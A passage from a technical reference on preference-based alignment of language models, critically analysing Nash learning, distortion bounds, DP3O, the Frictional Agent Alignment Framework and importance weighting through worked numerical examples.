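A cycle of preferences would force the equilibrium to mix responses. Suppose 40% of people rank the responses 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, 40% rank them 2, 3, 1 and 20% rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 1 then beats response 2 with probability 0.6, response 2 beats response 3 with probability 0.8, and response 3 beats response 1 with probability 0.6. Each response loses to one of the others, and the equilibrium assigns probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to responses 1, 2 and 3.

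Each response's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Response 2's large win over response 3 therefore raises the share of response 1, because only response 3 beats response 1. Response 2 has as many first choices as response 1 and the highest Borda score under equal sampling, but its equilibrium share is only a third of response 1's.

Munos and colleagues discuss a similar cycle among three groups of nearly equal size. A small change in group sizes shifts the equilibrium only slightly but can change which response has the highest fitted reward. They take this as a sign that the equilibrium is less sensitive to the makeup of the population. But a maximal lottery can also change abruptly, as in the earlier example of English and Spanish speakers.

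### Finding the equilibrium step by step

In practice, Munos and colleagues penalise both players for moving away from the reference policy:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\text{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The penalty is useful when the preference model is most accurate for the kind of responses the reference policy writes. It also guarantees that the game has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches it by repeating the following steps with a step size η:

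1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy: $\bar\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}$.
2. Find how often each response would beat a response drawn from the blend.
3. Raise the probability of the responses that do well: $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \bar\pi_t(y)\,e^{\,\eta P(y \succ \bar\pi_t)}$.

The step size starts at 1/τ and shrinks during training. With τ = 0.2 and a uniform reference policy, the running example develops as follows.

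| Step | Blend used as the opponent | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 / 0.333 / 0.333 | 0.401 / 0.474 / 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.366 / 0.387 / 0.248 | 0.427 / 0.450 / 0.124 |
| 3 | 0.390 / 0.400 / 0.210 | 0.441 / 0.435 / 0.124 |
| Limit | | 0.481 / 0.383 / 0.136 |

The first step gives the same policy as IPO with equal sampling and c = 5. IPO stops there, but Nash-MD then updates the opponent. As response 3 becomes rarer in the blend, beating it counts for less, and response 1 overtakes response 2 in the third step.

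Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps the divergence of the policy from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). In the example, this bound guarantees a divergence below 0.01 only after about 20,000 steps, though the policy reaches that level in two. The bound applies to the latest policy, whereas many older algorithms for such games guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, and storing that many copies of a language model would be impractical.

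A language model has too many possible responses to compute every win rate, so the practical version samples. For each prompt, the model writes a response y, the blend writes an opponent y′, and the preference model predicts which would win. Training then adjusts the probability of y in proportion to

$$P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The system generates y′ by mixing the two models' scores for each next token. This differs slightly from blending the probabilities of whole responses, and Munos and colleagues leave analysis of the difference to future work.

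Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising online posts, with a larger language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. The version that gave the reference model a weight of 0.125 in the blend beat an RLHF baseline 60% of the time and a version trained against itself 59% of the time. A version trained only against the fixed starting model beat the RLHF baseline 15% of the time. They say the experiment does not show that NLHF is better than RLHF, because the two use different learned preference models and they did not tune the settings carefully. The comparison among the NLHF versions is more informative because they shared the same settings, and it suggests that updating the opponent matters.

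### What stays the same when the sampling changes

The invariance applies to the equilibrium of a known table with a fixed reference policy, but the choice of reference policy still affects that equilibrium. In the running example, a penalty τ above about 0.62 keeps the policy so close to uniform that response 2 has the highest probability. With τ = 0.2 and a reference policy that gives the responses probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%, the equilibrium probabilities are 19%, 31% and 50%. If that reference policy also generated the responses in the dataset, the skew in the data would affect the final policy even with a perfectly estimated table.

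Munos and colleagues argue that the win rates a preference model learns do not depend on how the pairs were sampled. With unlimited data and a flexible enough preference model, the best prediction for any pair in the data is the true win rate, however often the pair appears. A developer who collects a new round of comparisons can therefore keep the old preference model and add to it.

The argument covers only the pairs that people compared. If nobody compared responses 1 and 3, a general preference model could assign that pair any probability, even one that no population with consistent rankings could produce. If it wrongly predicted that response 3 beats response 1 with probability 0.6, the unpenalised equilibrium would give response 3 about 17% of the time. Unrepresentative annotators also cause the preference model to learn the wrong probabilities, and changing the opponent cannot correct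 them.

Munos and colleagues acknowledge that an approximate preference model can still depend on the sampling. In the extreme case, a model that can represent only Bradley–Terry tables would learn the same fits as a reward model. The unpenalised equilibrium would then be to always give response 2 with equal sampling and response 1 with the 45/45/10 sample. Solving the game exactly does not remove this dependence if the table is a compromise between pairs. Real preference models are much more flexible, but they have to generalise across an enormous number of prompts and responses, so some compromise is likely.

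### How much average utility each method can lose

Winning comparisons is not the same as making people better off. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the difference with a quantity called *distortion*. They assume that each person u assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1, and prefers y to y′ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\kappa\,[u(y) - u(y')]\big),$$

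where a larger κ means that people choose the response they value more with greater reliability. Each individual follows Bradley–Terry, but the population need not. If U(π) is the average utility of a policy over the whole population, the distortion of a method is

$$\sup_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\max_{\pi} U(\pi)}{U(\pi_{\text{method}})}.$$

A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the best possible average. When the policy must stay within some distance of a reference policy, the best possible average is the maximum over policies within that distance, and the worst case is also taken over reference policies and distances.

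The bounds use the function

$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is close to κ/2 when κ is large. They assume unlimited comparisons.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on distance from the reference | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D(κ) | D(κ) |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about κ for large κ, at most D(κ)² | At least exponential in κ, and unbounded for some ways of pairing responses |
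| Any method, with one anonymous comparison per person | At least D(κ) | At least D(κ) |

If people choosing between a response they value at 0 and one they value at 1 pick the lower-valued one only 1% of the time, κ is about 4.6. Nash learning then has a distortion of 2.34, so it achieves at least 43% of the best average utility. Without a distance limit, the upper bound on distortion for RLHF and DPO is about 5.5.

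The proof for Nash learning is short. The logistic curve is steepest at zero and flattens out on both sides, so straight lines can bound it. Gölz and colleagues show that for any two responses,

$$P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \kappa\Big[\tfrac14\,U(y) - \ell\,U(y')\Big], \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12}{\kappa}.$$

The inequality also holds for averages over policies. The Nash policy does not lose to any allowed opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. With that policy as the opponent, the left side is at least zero, so the opponent's average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) = D(κ) times that of the Nash policy. The argument does not depend on μ, and it also works for other limits on the distance from the reference policy, as long as the allowed policies form a closed convex set. For the Borda rule, the proof must instead use the average opponent in μ, which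 requires applying the inequality twice and squares the bound.

### How reward models can fail badly

The exponential loss arises when the dataset and the reference policy favour different responses. The following numbers illustrate Gölz and colleagues' construction with κ = 10.

| | Response a | Response b | Response c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 99.9% of people | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 0.1% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
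| Share of the sampled responses | 0.05% | 0.05% | 99.9% |

Responses a and b are nearly always compared with c and nearly always lose. But b wins about 0.10% of those comparisons, because of the small group that loves it, while a wins about 0.06%. The reward model therefore scores b above a, even though people prefer a to b 73% of the time in direct comparisons.

This would not matter if the trained model could output c, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. Suppose the reference policy outputs a and b about half the time each and almost never outputs c, and the distance limit allows any mix of a and b but keeps c rare. A model trained with RLHF then outputs b almost every time, for an average utility of about 0.001. Nash learning is based on the comparison between a and b, which favors a, so it yields an average utility of about 0.1. RLHF therefore reduces average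 utility by a factor of about 100, while the bound on the reduction for Nash learning at κ = 10 is a factor of about 5.

The example requires a very lopsided sample, so it shows what is possible rather than typical. It also requires a mismatch between μ and the reference policy. When the two are equal, Gölz and colleagues know only that the distortion of RLHF can be at least about κ, and they leave the exact answer open. Developers who reuse an old dataset usually have a mismatch, though a less extreme one.

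The unbounded case can occur only if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues mention Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often and ranks all models with a Bradley–Terry fit. They say this selection could distort the ranking, but they do not measure whether it does.

Nash learning still needs enough data to achieve its bound. With a finite dataset, the guarantee weakens by a term that grows as the smallest sampling probability of any response shrinks. When that term is small, halving this probability roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed for the same error. Almost every possible response from a language model has a tiny probability, so the finite-data bound is of little practical use there.

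### Strong preferences and minorities

One objection to Nash learning is that it counts a mild preference the same as a strong one. Gölz and colleagues' lower bound partly answers this, because it shows that no method can do better in the worst case if each person makes only one anonymous comparison. Suppose κ = 4.6 and 19% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's mild one nearly cancel, so every comparison splits about 50:50. The special response has about 2.3 times the average utility of any other, but the votes don't identify it. With enough responses to choose from, a method is unlikely to guess it.

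Collecting several answers from each person could reveal the special response, but Nash learning would not use that information because its only input is the preference table. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under certain structural conditions, two comparisons per person can identify the mix of preferences. Knowing that mix would allow a developer to optimise other goals directly.

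The guarantee also depends on how people's utilities are scaled. The ratio measures utilities from a zero point that we cannot infer from the votes, and it assumes that everyone's utilities fit the same range from 0 to 1. The guarantee also weakens as people choose more reliably, because people who always pick their favourite give no indication of how much they prefer it. At κ = 20, Nash learning guarantees only a tenth of the best average utility.

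The objection about minorities is harder to answer. In the running example, the unpenalised equilibrium always gives response 1, which is the last choice of 40% of people in populations A and C. Munos and colleagues reply with their example of three groups, where the equilibrium gives each response about a third of the time because the majorities form a cycle. This reflects the population's diversity better than a single response would. But when one response beats all the others, the equilibrium always gives that response, whatever the minority prefers.

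The penalty softens this result, leaving response 2 with 38% probability in the running example at τ = 0.2. It does this by keeping the policy near the reference, not by protecting people who prefer response 2. It also leaves response 3 with 14%, although nobody in population C ranks it first.

A high average can also hide unequal treatment. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but an objective that multiplies people's utilities would score the first higher. Gölz and colleagues accept this limitation and describe high average utility as necessary but not sufficient for aligning a model with a varied population.

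### Computational cost and offline distillation

Nash-MD takes more compute than DPO because it needs a separate preference model and has to generate responses throughout training. The language model's responses are compared against others generated by combining it with the reference model. The human votes can come from a fixed dataset, but the preference model has to evaluate new responses that no annotator has seen, as the reward model does in RLHF.

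The equilibrium is much easier to compute when a prompt has only a few candidate responses. Halpern and colleagues note that linear programming, a standard technique, can find it directly. With ten stored responses, the preference model has to make 45 predictions per prompt, one for each pair. The resulting policy would be an equilibrium only among those ten responses, so a response outside the list could still beat it.

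A cheaper approach keeps the separate preference model but drops the game. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, train a preference model on the fixed dataset and use its predictions as labels for DPO. In their method, DP3O, the target probability for the recorded winner of a pair is

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p,$$

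where p̂ is the preference model's predicted probability that the winner wins, and α is between 0 and 1. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary DPO. If the true split is 60:40, the preference model predicts it correctly and α = 0.5, a vote for the more popular response sets a target of 0.8 instead of 1. The score gap then has a finite target even when a pair has only one vote.

Zhang and colleagues developed the method after finding that a separate preference model predicted preferences better than a DPO model trained on the same data from the same starting point. When they trained both kinds of model on randomly flipped labels, the DPO model could memorise the labels completely, while the separate model stayed at chance. This suggests that DPO is more prone to fitting noise in individual votes.

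In the controlled experiment, a reward model provided the true preferences, and the trained language model had 2.8 billion parameters. The win rates average results against the starting model and against the dataset's preferred responses. Over three rounds, iterative DPO generates new responses and labels them with a learned preference model.

| Method | Win rate | With 30% of labels flipped | With 45% flipped | Training time |
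|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| Distillation of reward gaps | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% | 1.54 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

With clean labels, DP3O closed about half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO, and it took 42% less time than the iterative method. Zhang and colleagues call its performance comparable to iterative DPO, but that overstates the result, since DP3O still trails by nearly five points. Its advantage is clearer with noisy labels. Iterative DPO turns the preference model's uncertain predictions into definite winners and losers, so mistakes can build up over the rounds, whereas DP3O keeps the uncertainty.

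DP3O lacks the invariance of Nash learning. Its preference model and language model both use Bradley–Terry, and the preferences in this experiment also followed Bradley–Terry. In the running example with unlimited data, the preference model would learn the same compromise as DPO and the language model would reproduce it, so the ranking would still depend on the sampling. Dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption from the preference model would not change this, because the language model would still have to fit the predictions with one score per response, and the pairs in the dataset would still determine the weights.

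## The Frictional Agent Alignment Framework

Nash learning's equilibrium does not depend on which pairs people compared, but finding it means generating and comparing new responses throughout training. Nath and colleagues wanted a method that is similarly insensitive to the choice of pairs but trains on a fixed dataset. Their Frictional Agent Alignment Framework (FAAF) starts from a two-player objective that does not include the sampling distribution μ. However, its training loss compares pairs of responses drawn from μ, and the population optimum of that loss changes with μ in much the same way as IPO's.

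### Frictive states and friction interventions

A *frictive state* arises when people working on a shared task hold contradictory beliefs about something relevant to it, such as when one person believes a proposition and another sees evidence against it. Nath and colleagues call the state *functionally frictive* if the conflict holds up the task or puts it at serious risk. Other conflicts concern trivial details and can safely go unresolved.

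A *friction intervention*, a remark that prompts a group to re-examine the evidence, need not contradict anyone and should not give away the answer. In one dialogue from the Weights Task, the participants assume that the blocks' weights increase in steps of ten grams, but they have not established the purple block's weight. The preferred intervention proposes checking whether the purple block fits the pattern. The rejected one suggests that the weights might follow no pattern, which would push the group away from structured reasoning.

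In the formulas below, x is the dialogue so far, φ is a plain-English description of the frictive state, and f is an intervention.

### The two-player objective

FAAF's objective is

$$\min_{\pi_\phi}\max_{\pi_f}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[P(f \succ \phi \mid x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_f\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}} \mid \phi,x) + \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\phi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}} \mid x)\Big].$$

Here P(f ≻ φ | x) is the probability that an expert would prefer making the intervention to leaving the frictive state as it is. The policy π_f generates interventions to maximise this probability, while π_φ generates descriptions of frictive states to minimise it. The objective penalises both for moving away from the reference policy.

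For a given frictive state, the best intervention policy has the familiar exponential form:

$$\pi_f^*(f \mid \phi,x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f \mid \phi,x)\,e^{P(f \succ \phi \mid x)/\beta}}{Z(\phi,x)}.$$

Substituting it into the objective leaves β log Z(φ,x) plus the penalty on π_φ, and minimising that gives

$$\pi_\phi^*(\phi \mid x) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\phi \mid x)}{Z(\phi,x)}.$$

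(Nath and colleagues print an extra β in the exponent of Z, but this β does not follow from the line before it.) Z is large when ordinary interventions easily improve on a frictive state, so π_φ* favours the states that are hardest to improve on.

Neither solution contains μ, because each intervention is compared with the frictive state, not with other interventions. If annotators judged each intervention against leaving the group alone, skewed sampling would make some estimates noisier but would not change the optimum. The same is true of approval labels for single responses.

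### From two policies to one squared loss

Taking logarithms of π_f* and subtracting the result for one intervention from the result for another removes Z:

$$P(f_1 \succ \phi \mid x) - P(f_2 \succ \phi \mid x) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_f^*(f_1 \mid \phi,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_1 \mid \phi,x)} - \log\frac{\pi_f^*(f_2 \mid \phi,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_2 \mid \phi,x)}\right].$$

This would be enough to build a loss, but Nath and colleagues wanted the loss to include the frictive-state policy too, so they eliminate Z in another way. They set f equal to φ and use the fact that comparing φ with itself gives a tie. This introduces π_f*(φ|φ,x), the probability of repeating the frictive state instead of intervening, which they replace with the ratio π_φ*(φ|x)/π_φ*(f|x). After the subtraction, a second log-ratio remains, in which the probability of the intervention is not conditioned on φ.

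A single language model π plays both roles in training. For a winning intervention f_w and a losing one f_l, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FAAF}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(1 - \beta(\Delta R + \Delta R')\big)^2\Big],$$

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta R &= \log\frac{\pi(f_w \mid \phi,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_w \mid \phi,x)} - \log\frac{\pi(f_l \mid \phi,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_l \mid \phi,x)},\\
\Delta R' &= \log\frac{\pi(f_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(f_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_l \mid x)}.
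\end{aligned}$$

The model computes ΔR with the frictive state in its prompt and ΔR′ without it.

The step that produces ΔR′ is doubtful. The probability π_f*(φ|φ,x) is the same for every intervention, so it should cancel in the subtraction, as Z did, but the ratio that replaces it varies with f and does not cancel. Nath and colleagues justify the replacement by assuming that successive choices are independent, but independence gives π(φ|φ,x) = π(φ|x), which equals their ratio only if π(f|x) = 1. ΔR′ is therefore better understood as an extra regularising term than as a consequence of the objective.

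The loss also changes what is being compared. The left side of the equation above compares two interventions' chances of being preferred to the frictive state, but the dataset records which of two interventions won. Nath and colleagues set the left side to one for every record, as if everyone preferred the winner to leaving the conflict alone and nobody preferred the loser. Suppose 80% of people prefer a first intervention to leaving the conflict alone and 70% prefer a second, but only 45% prefer the first to the second. This can happen even if each person ranks the options consistently. The objective then favours the first intervention, while a loss fitted to direct comparisons favours the second.

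The loss also no longer involves an adversary. It is simply minimised, and it has no term for the probability of generating a particular φ.

### The argument for robustness

The same laboratory had raised concerns about sampling before FAAF. In *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) describe a case with three responses where most comparisons involve the first two, so a Bradley–Terry fit may misjudge the third. They train a separate reward model and distill its scores into the language model. But they fit the reward model to the same pairs, so this does not remove the skew.

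Nath and colleagues claim that FAAF's two-player objective "decouples from data skew". In an appendix, they make the weaker claim that combining the two log-ratios reduces the influence of examples that are unusually frequent or unusually good. If the description of a frictive state is poor but the intervention is good, the conditioned ratio may give little useful signal, while the unconditioned ratio still raises the intervention's probability. They acknowledge that any finite dataset will introduce some bias, and they do not say that the trained policy is independent of the data distribution.

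That is a reasonable argument for robustness to badly written frictive states, but it does not extend to uneven comparison frequencies, because both ratios are computed from the same pairs. A comparison that appears ten times as often as another has ten times the weight in both ratios.

Conditioning on φ could also help with skew in how often each type of conflict appears in the data. An intervention that usually wins when the conflict is about a measurement may lose when it is about the rules, so its pooled win rate depends on the mix of conflicts, much as it depends on the mix of annotators. A model that learns the two cases separately avoids this dependence. The benefit is limited because GPT-4o inferred φ from the dialogue, so φ mainly makes explicit what x already contains. Leaving φ out of the unconditioned ratio also reduces the benefit.

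### Why the optimum still depends on μ

The following derivation is this reference's own. It assumes unlimited data for a fixed dialogue and frictive state, with both interventions in each pair drawn independently from μ. It also assumes the model can freely set the conditioned and unconditioned probability of every intervention.

Let s(f) be the sum of the two log-ratios for an intervention:

$$s(f) = \log\frac{\pi(f \mid \phi,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f \mid \phi,x)} + \log\frac{\pi(f \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f \mid x)}.$$

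Then ΔR + ΔR′ is s(f_w) − s(f_l). Consider a pair f and f′, and let h = s(f) − s(f′). A share P of people prefer f, and their records contribute (1 − βh)². Everyone else's records contribute (1 + βh)². The average is

$$P(1-\beta h)^2 + (1-P)(1+\beta h)^2 = \big(\beta h - (2P-1)\big)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The target for βh is therefore 2P − 1. Setting the derivative with respect to s(f) to zero, with the other interventions weighted by μ, gives

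$$\sum_{f'}\mu(f')\Big[\beta\big(s(f)-s(f')\big) - \big(2P(f \succ f')-1\big)\Big] = 0,$$

and so

$$s(f) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,B(f) + \text{constant},$$

where B is the Borda score. This is IPO's solution with c = 2/β, except that the sum of two log-ratios takes the place of one. If the same dialogue has several frictive states, the result holds for each of them.

In the running example, the summed score of response 1 minus that of response 2 is 2(0.1 − 0.4μ(3))/β. At β = 0.2, this difference is −0.33 under equal sampling, 0.60 under the 45/45/10 sample and −2.2 under the 10/10/80 sample. It changes sign at μ(3) = 0.25, which is also where the Borda leader changes.

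The loss fixes only the sum, so it does not determine the policy. The model could put all the preference into the unconditioned probabilities and leave the conditioned ones at their reference values. It could even reverse the ranking in one set of probabilities and compensate in the other. Nath and colleagues' proof that the optimum is unique does not account for changes that cancel between the two ratios. It also assumes that the loss can reach zero. This is impossible when the data compare every pair of three interventions, even if everyone ranks them the same way. As with IPO, the gap between the first and third must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps, so all three cannot match the same fixed target.

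Training may still produce a sensible split. If the two sets of probabilities had separate parameters and both started at the reference policy, gradient descent would update them identically and divide the sum equally. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.2, training would then produce exactly the policy that IPO gives at c = 5.

Nath and colleagues' implementation departs from these assumptions by dividing each log-probability by the intervention's length in tokens. This changes how much the probabilities shift, but the length-adjusted sums still follow the Borda scores. The pairs in their datasets were also not drawn independently.

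### How GPT-4o produced the data

OpenAI's GPT-4o described the frictive states, wrote the interventions and scored them out of ten. For DeliData, it read 15 utterances at a time and produced 6,238 training records. Nath and colleagues then swapped the cards in the logic puzzle for equivalent ones, such as one vowel for another, and obtained 68,618 pairs, or about eleven near-identical versions of each original record. The preferred interventions averaged 8.0 and the rejected ones 4.0.

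The ten real Weights Task dialogues were too few for training, so Nath and colleagues had GPT-4o write 3,362 new ones with simulated participants with different personalities. GPT-4o wrote six interventions for each frictive state. Pairing the lowest-scoring intervention with each higher-scoring one gave about 56,700 training pairs. Nath and colleagues reserved 4,299 pairs based on the real dialogues for testing.

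This pairing creates a strong skew of its own. If all six scores differ, one frictive state yields five pairs with the same loser. The loss for these pairs is zero when all five winners have an equal lead over that loser, so the model can't learn from them which winner is best. It can learn this only from similar interventions in other dialogues, although GPT-4o's scores had already ranked all six interventions.

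Two undergraduates checked 50 pairs from each task. They mostly agreed on which intervention was better, with a Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) of 0.92 for DeliData and 0.58 for the Weights Task. Their agreement on qualities such as specificity was much lower, at 0.21 and 0.004. The check gives some support to GPT-4o's choice of winners, but two people are too few to show how preferences vary across a population.

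### What the experiments found

Nath and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct with FAAF, DPO, IPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF. GPT-4o then compared each model's interventions with those of a supervised baseline trained only to imitate the winning interventions.

| Method | DeliData | Weights Task, simulated | Weights Task, original |
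|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.9% | 73.6% | 76.0% |
| IPO | 70.1% | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| DPO | 70.8% | 82.9% | 89.0% |
| FAAF | 75.7% | 91.5% | 90.9% |

FAAF's lead over DPO is clear on the simulated Weights Task and smaller but probably real on DeliData. On the original dialogues, its lead of 1.9 points is smaller than the standard error of each figure, which is about three points. Errors of that size imply only about 100 judgments per method, compared with about 1,000 on each of the other test sets.

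GPT-4o judged models trained on its own writing and preferences. Nath and colleagues argue that asking it to choose between two interventions reduces the resulting bias because it considers only the options presented. But GPT-4o was also shown a "gold" intervention, which it had written in the published examples, and asked how closely each candidate matched it. This does not automatically favour FAAF over DPO, since all the methods learned from GPT-4o's data. However, the win rates measure how well the interventions match GPT-4o's preferences, not how well they help a group.

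Nath and colleagues ablated the log-ratios one at a time and compared the resulting models directly with DPO and IPO. They scored the models with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model that they had trained on the same preference pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss.

| Version of FAAF | DeliData: wins against DPO / IPO | Simulated: wins against DPO / IPO | Original: wins against DPO / IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
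| Only the ratio without φ | 74.0% / 53.6% | 70.4% / 68.6% | 76.0% / 58.0% |
| Only the ratio with φ | 73.2% / 54.2% | 70.8% / 72.2% | 72.0% / 62.0% |
| Both ratios | 75.6% / 79.6% | 72.8% / 73.7% | 74.0% / 74.0% |

Combining the ratios makes a large difference against IPO on DeliData but almost none against DPO on any dataset. With only the φ-conditioned ratio, FAAF's loss has the same form as IPO's, so its large advantage over IPO on the simulated Weights Task (72.2%) must come from something else, likely the training settings. Nath and colleagues trained FAAF with a smaller batch and a learning rate a tenth as large, and chose its β after trying four values. These settings may also explain some of the full method's advantage.

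The ablation also changes the strength of training. With both ratios, the model can reach the target 1/β by moving each half as far as it would have to move one alone. A fairer comparison would tune β separately for each version.

β = 10 was the best of the four values. It sets a target of 0.1 per token for the sum of the ratios. If the ratios contribute equally, a typical 22-token winner becomes about three times as probable relative to a loser of the same length. At β = 0.01 the target is 100 per token, which the model can approach only by making the loser astronomically improbable. This probably explains why training failed at that value.

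None of these experiments tests whether FAAF recovers preferences from skewed samples. Nath and colleagues built one training set for each task and never varied μ while holding the preferences fixed. They also had no known preference table to compare the results with, since GPT-4o's scores gave each pair a winner but no percentage. The resampling test described earlier would vary μ and provide such a table. The original Weights Task comes closest, because its transcripts of real speech differ considerably from the simulated dialogues. But it tests generalisation to new prompts, and GPT-4o labelled both versions. The results are reasonable evidence that FAAF is a good method for producing interventions that GPT-4o prefers.

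### Follow-up work

The original evaluation scored each intervention without continuing the conversation. In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) let the dialogue continue, with GPT-4o-mini playing the participants. They ran 50 ten-turn dialogues for each task and method. On DeliData's puzzle, groups assisted by FAAF reached the exact solution 48.5% of the time, compared with 41.8% for DPO and 35.2% for IPO.

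In a second condition, they told the simulated participants to acknowledge the interventions but not act on them. FAAF's success rate rose to 52.6%, compared with 42.8% for DPO. It is odd that groups did better when told not to act on the advice. The participants may not have followed the instruction, or something other than taking the advice may have improved their answers. The Weights Task shows a similar pattern. After a penalty for errors, the number of agreed facts rose from 4.6 to 7.8 for FAAF's groups when they were told to ignore the interventions, and from 4.9 to 5.3 for DPO's.

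Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy explain FAAF's advantage with a theorem that policies trained by DPO or IPO ignore how collaborators reinterpret what they hear. But they also state that FAAF with only the φ-conditioned ratio is equivalent to IPO with the frictive state in the prompt. The other ratio doesn't include the collaborators' reactions either, so the theorem does not explain why FAAF should do better. The equivalence does support the derivation above. Their version of the loss halves the target for the summed ratios, so the solution becomes s(f) = B(f)/β plus a constant, but it still depends on μ in the same way.

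FAAF learns what to say about a conflict, but Nath and colleagues leave when to speak for future work. *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs* (2026) treats speaking, deferring, clarifying and refusing as explicit choices. *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (2026) calls FAAF the first empirical implementation of this approach and extends it to conversations whose participants do not all perceive the same things. The approach uses one policy to decide whether and how to intervene and another to word the remark.

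Training the first of these policies would require evidence about when silence is better than intervening. FAAF's datasets cannot provide it because every record compares two interventions. Comparisons between intervening and leaving the group alone would help, and FAAF's original objective also requires them.

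## Reweighting and worst-case training

DPO, IPO and FAAF all give a pair of responses more influence the more often it appears in the data. A developer can counter this by changing how much each record counts. *Importance weighting* multiplies a record's loss by the frequency its pair should have, divided by the frequency it does have. For DPO, this gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IW}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{t(w_i,l_i)}{m(w_i,l_i)}\,\log\Big(1 + e^{\,s(x_i,\,l_i)-s(x_i,\,w_i)}\Big),$$

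where m is the share of records that compare the two responses and t is the share the developer wants. With unlimited data, the weighted loss has the same optimum as DPO on a dataset with the target frequencies.

### Choosing the frequencies

In the running example with the 45/45/10 sample, 40.5% of records compare responses 1 and 2, 9% compare responses 1 and 3, and 9% compare responses 2 and 3. Under equal sampling, each share would be 22.2%. The weights are therefore 0.55 for the pair 1–2 and 2.47 for the pairs that include response 3, a ratio of 4.5. Reweighting lowers the fitted probability that response 1 beats response 2 from 0.56 to 0.46, so response 2 now ranks first.

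The true probability is 0.60, so the weighted fit is less accurate on this pair than the unweighted one. Weighting replaces an accidental sampling distribution with a chosen one, but the Bradley–Terry model still has to spread its error over the pairs. The comparisons give no reason to prefer equal shares to a target in which response 3 makes up 10%, yet this choice determines which response wins. When the sampling frequencies do not affect the optimum, as with a Bradley–Terry table that the language model can express, the weights only add noise.

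The noise can be considerable. By a standard rule of thumb, 1,000 comparisons of different responses from the 45/45/10 sample carry about as much information after weighting as 620 unweighted ones. The problem is much worse with language models, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token of a 100-token response is 5% more likely under the target than under μ, the whole response is about 130 times more likely. A pair of such responses gets a weight of about 17,000, so a single vote on it can outweigh thousands of others.

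The developer also needs to know m. When almost every pair of texts appears only once, the developer cannot estimate m by counting records, and instead needs access to the model that generated the responses to compute their probabilities. Weighting also cannot replace missing comparisons: if nobody compared responses 1 and 3, there is no record to multiply.

### Weights that follow the model

One natural target is the model's own distribution, which changes during training. Reweighting then makes the data resemble a dataset in which the model wrote both responses in every pair. In the running example with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, DPO with exact weights converges to probabilities of 0.46, 0.39 and 0.15, whichever full-support μ produced the data. Response 1 leads because the model rarely produces response 3, so wins over response 3 carry little weight. The result still depends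 on β and the reference policy, as it does in the penalised version of Nash learning.

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO; Zhou et al., 2024) roughly applies this idea to language models. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes it as DPO with more weight on pairs that the current model would plausibly produce. Training treats the weights as constants, so the model cannot lower its loss by shrinking them. A basic version also adjusts for length. But an exact importance weight would also divide by the pair's probability under μ. Without that division, pairs that μ produces too often keep their extra influence.

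*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) concludes that WPO does not correctly adjust for responses written by another model, although WPO consistently improved on DPO in its experiments. The improvement is therefore good evidence for emphasising relevant pairs, but weak evidence that importance weighting recovers preferences. *SIPO* (2025) does use the ratio of the model's probability to the sampling probability, but for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. It caps the ratio at each step, which makes training less noisy but means the weighting no longer matches the target exactly.

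### Near-duplicate responses

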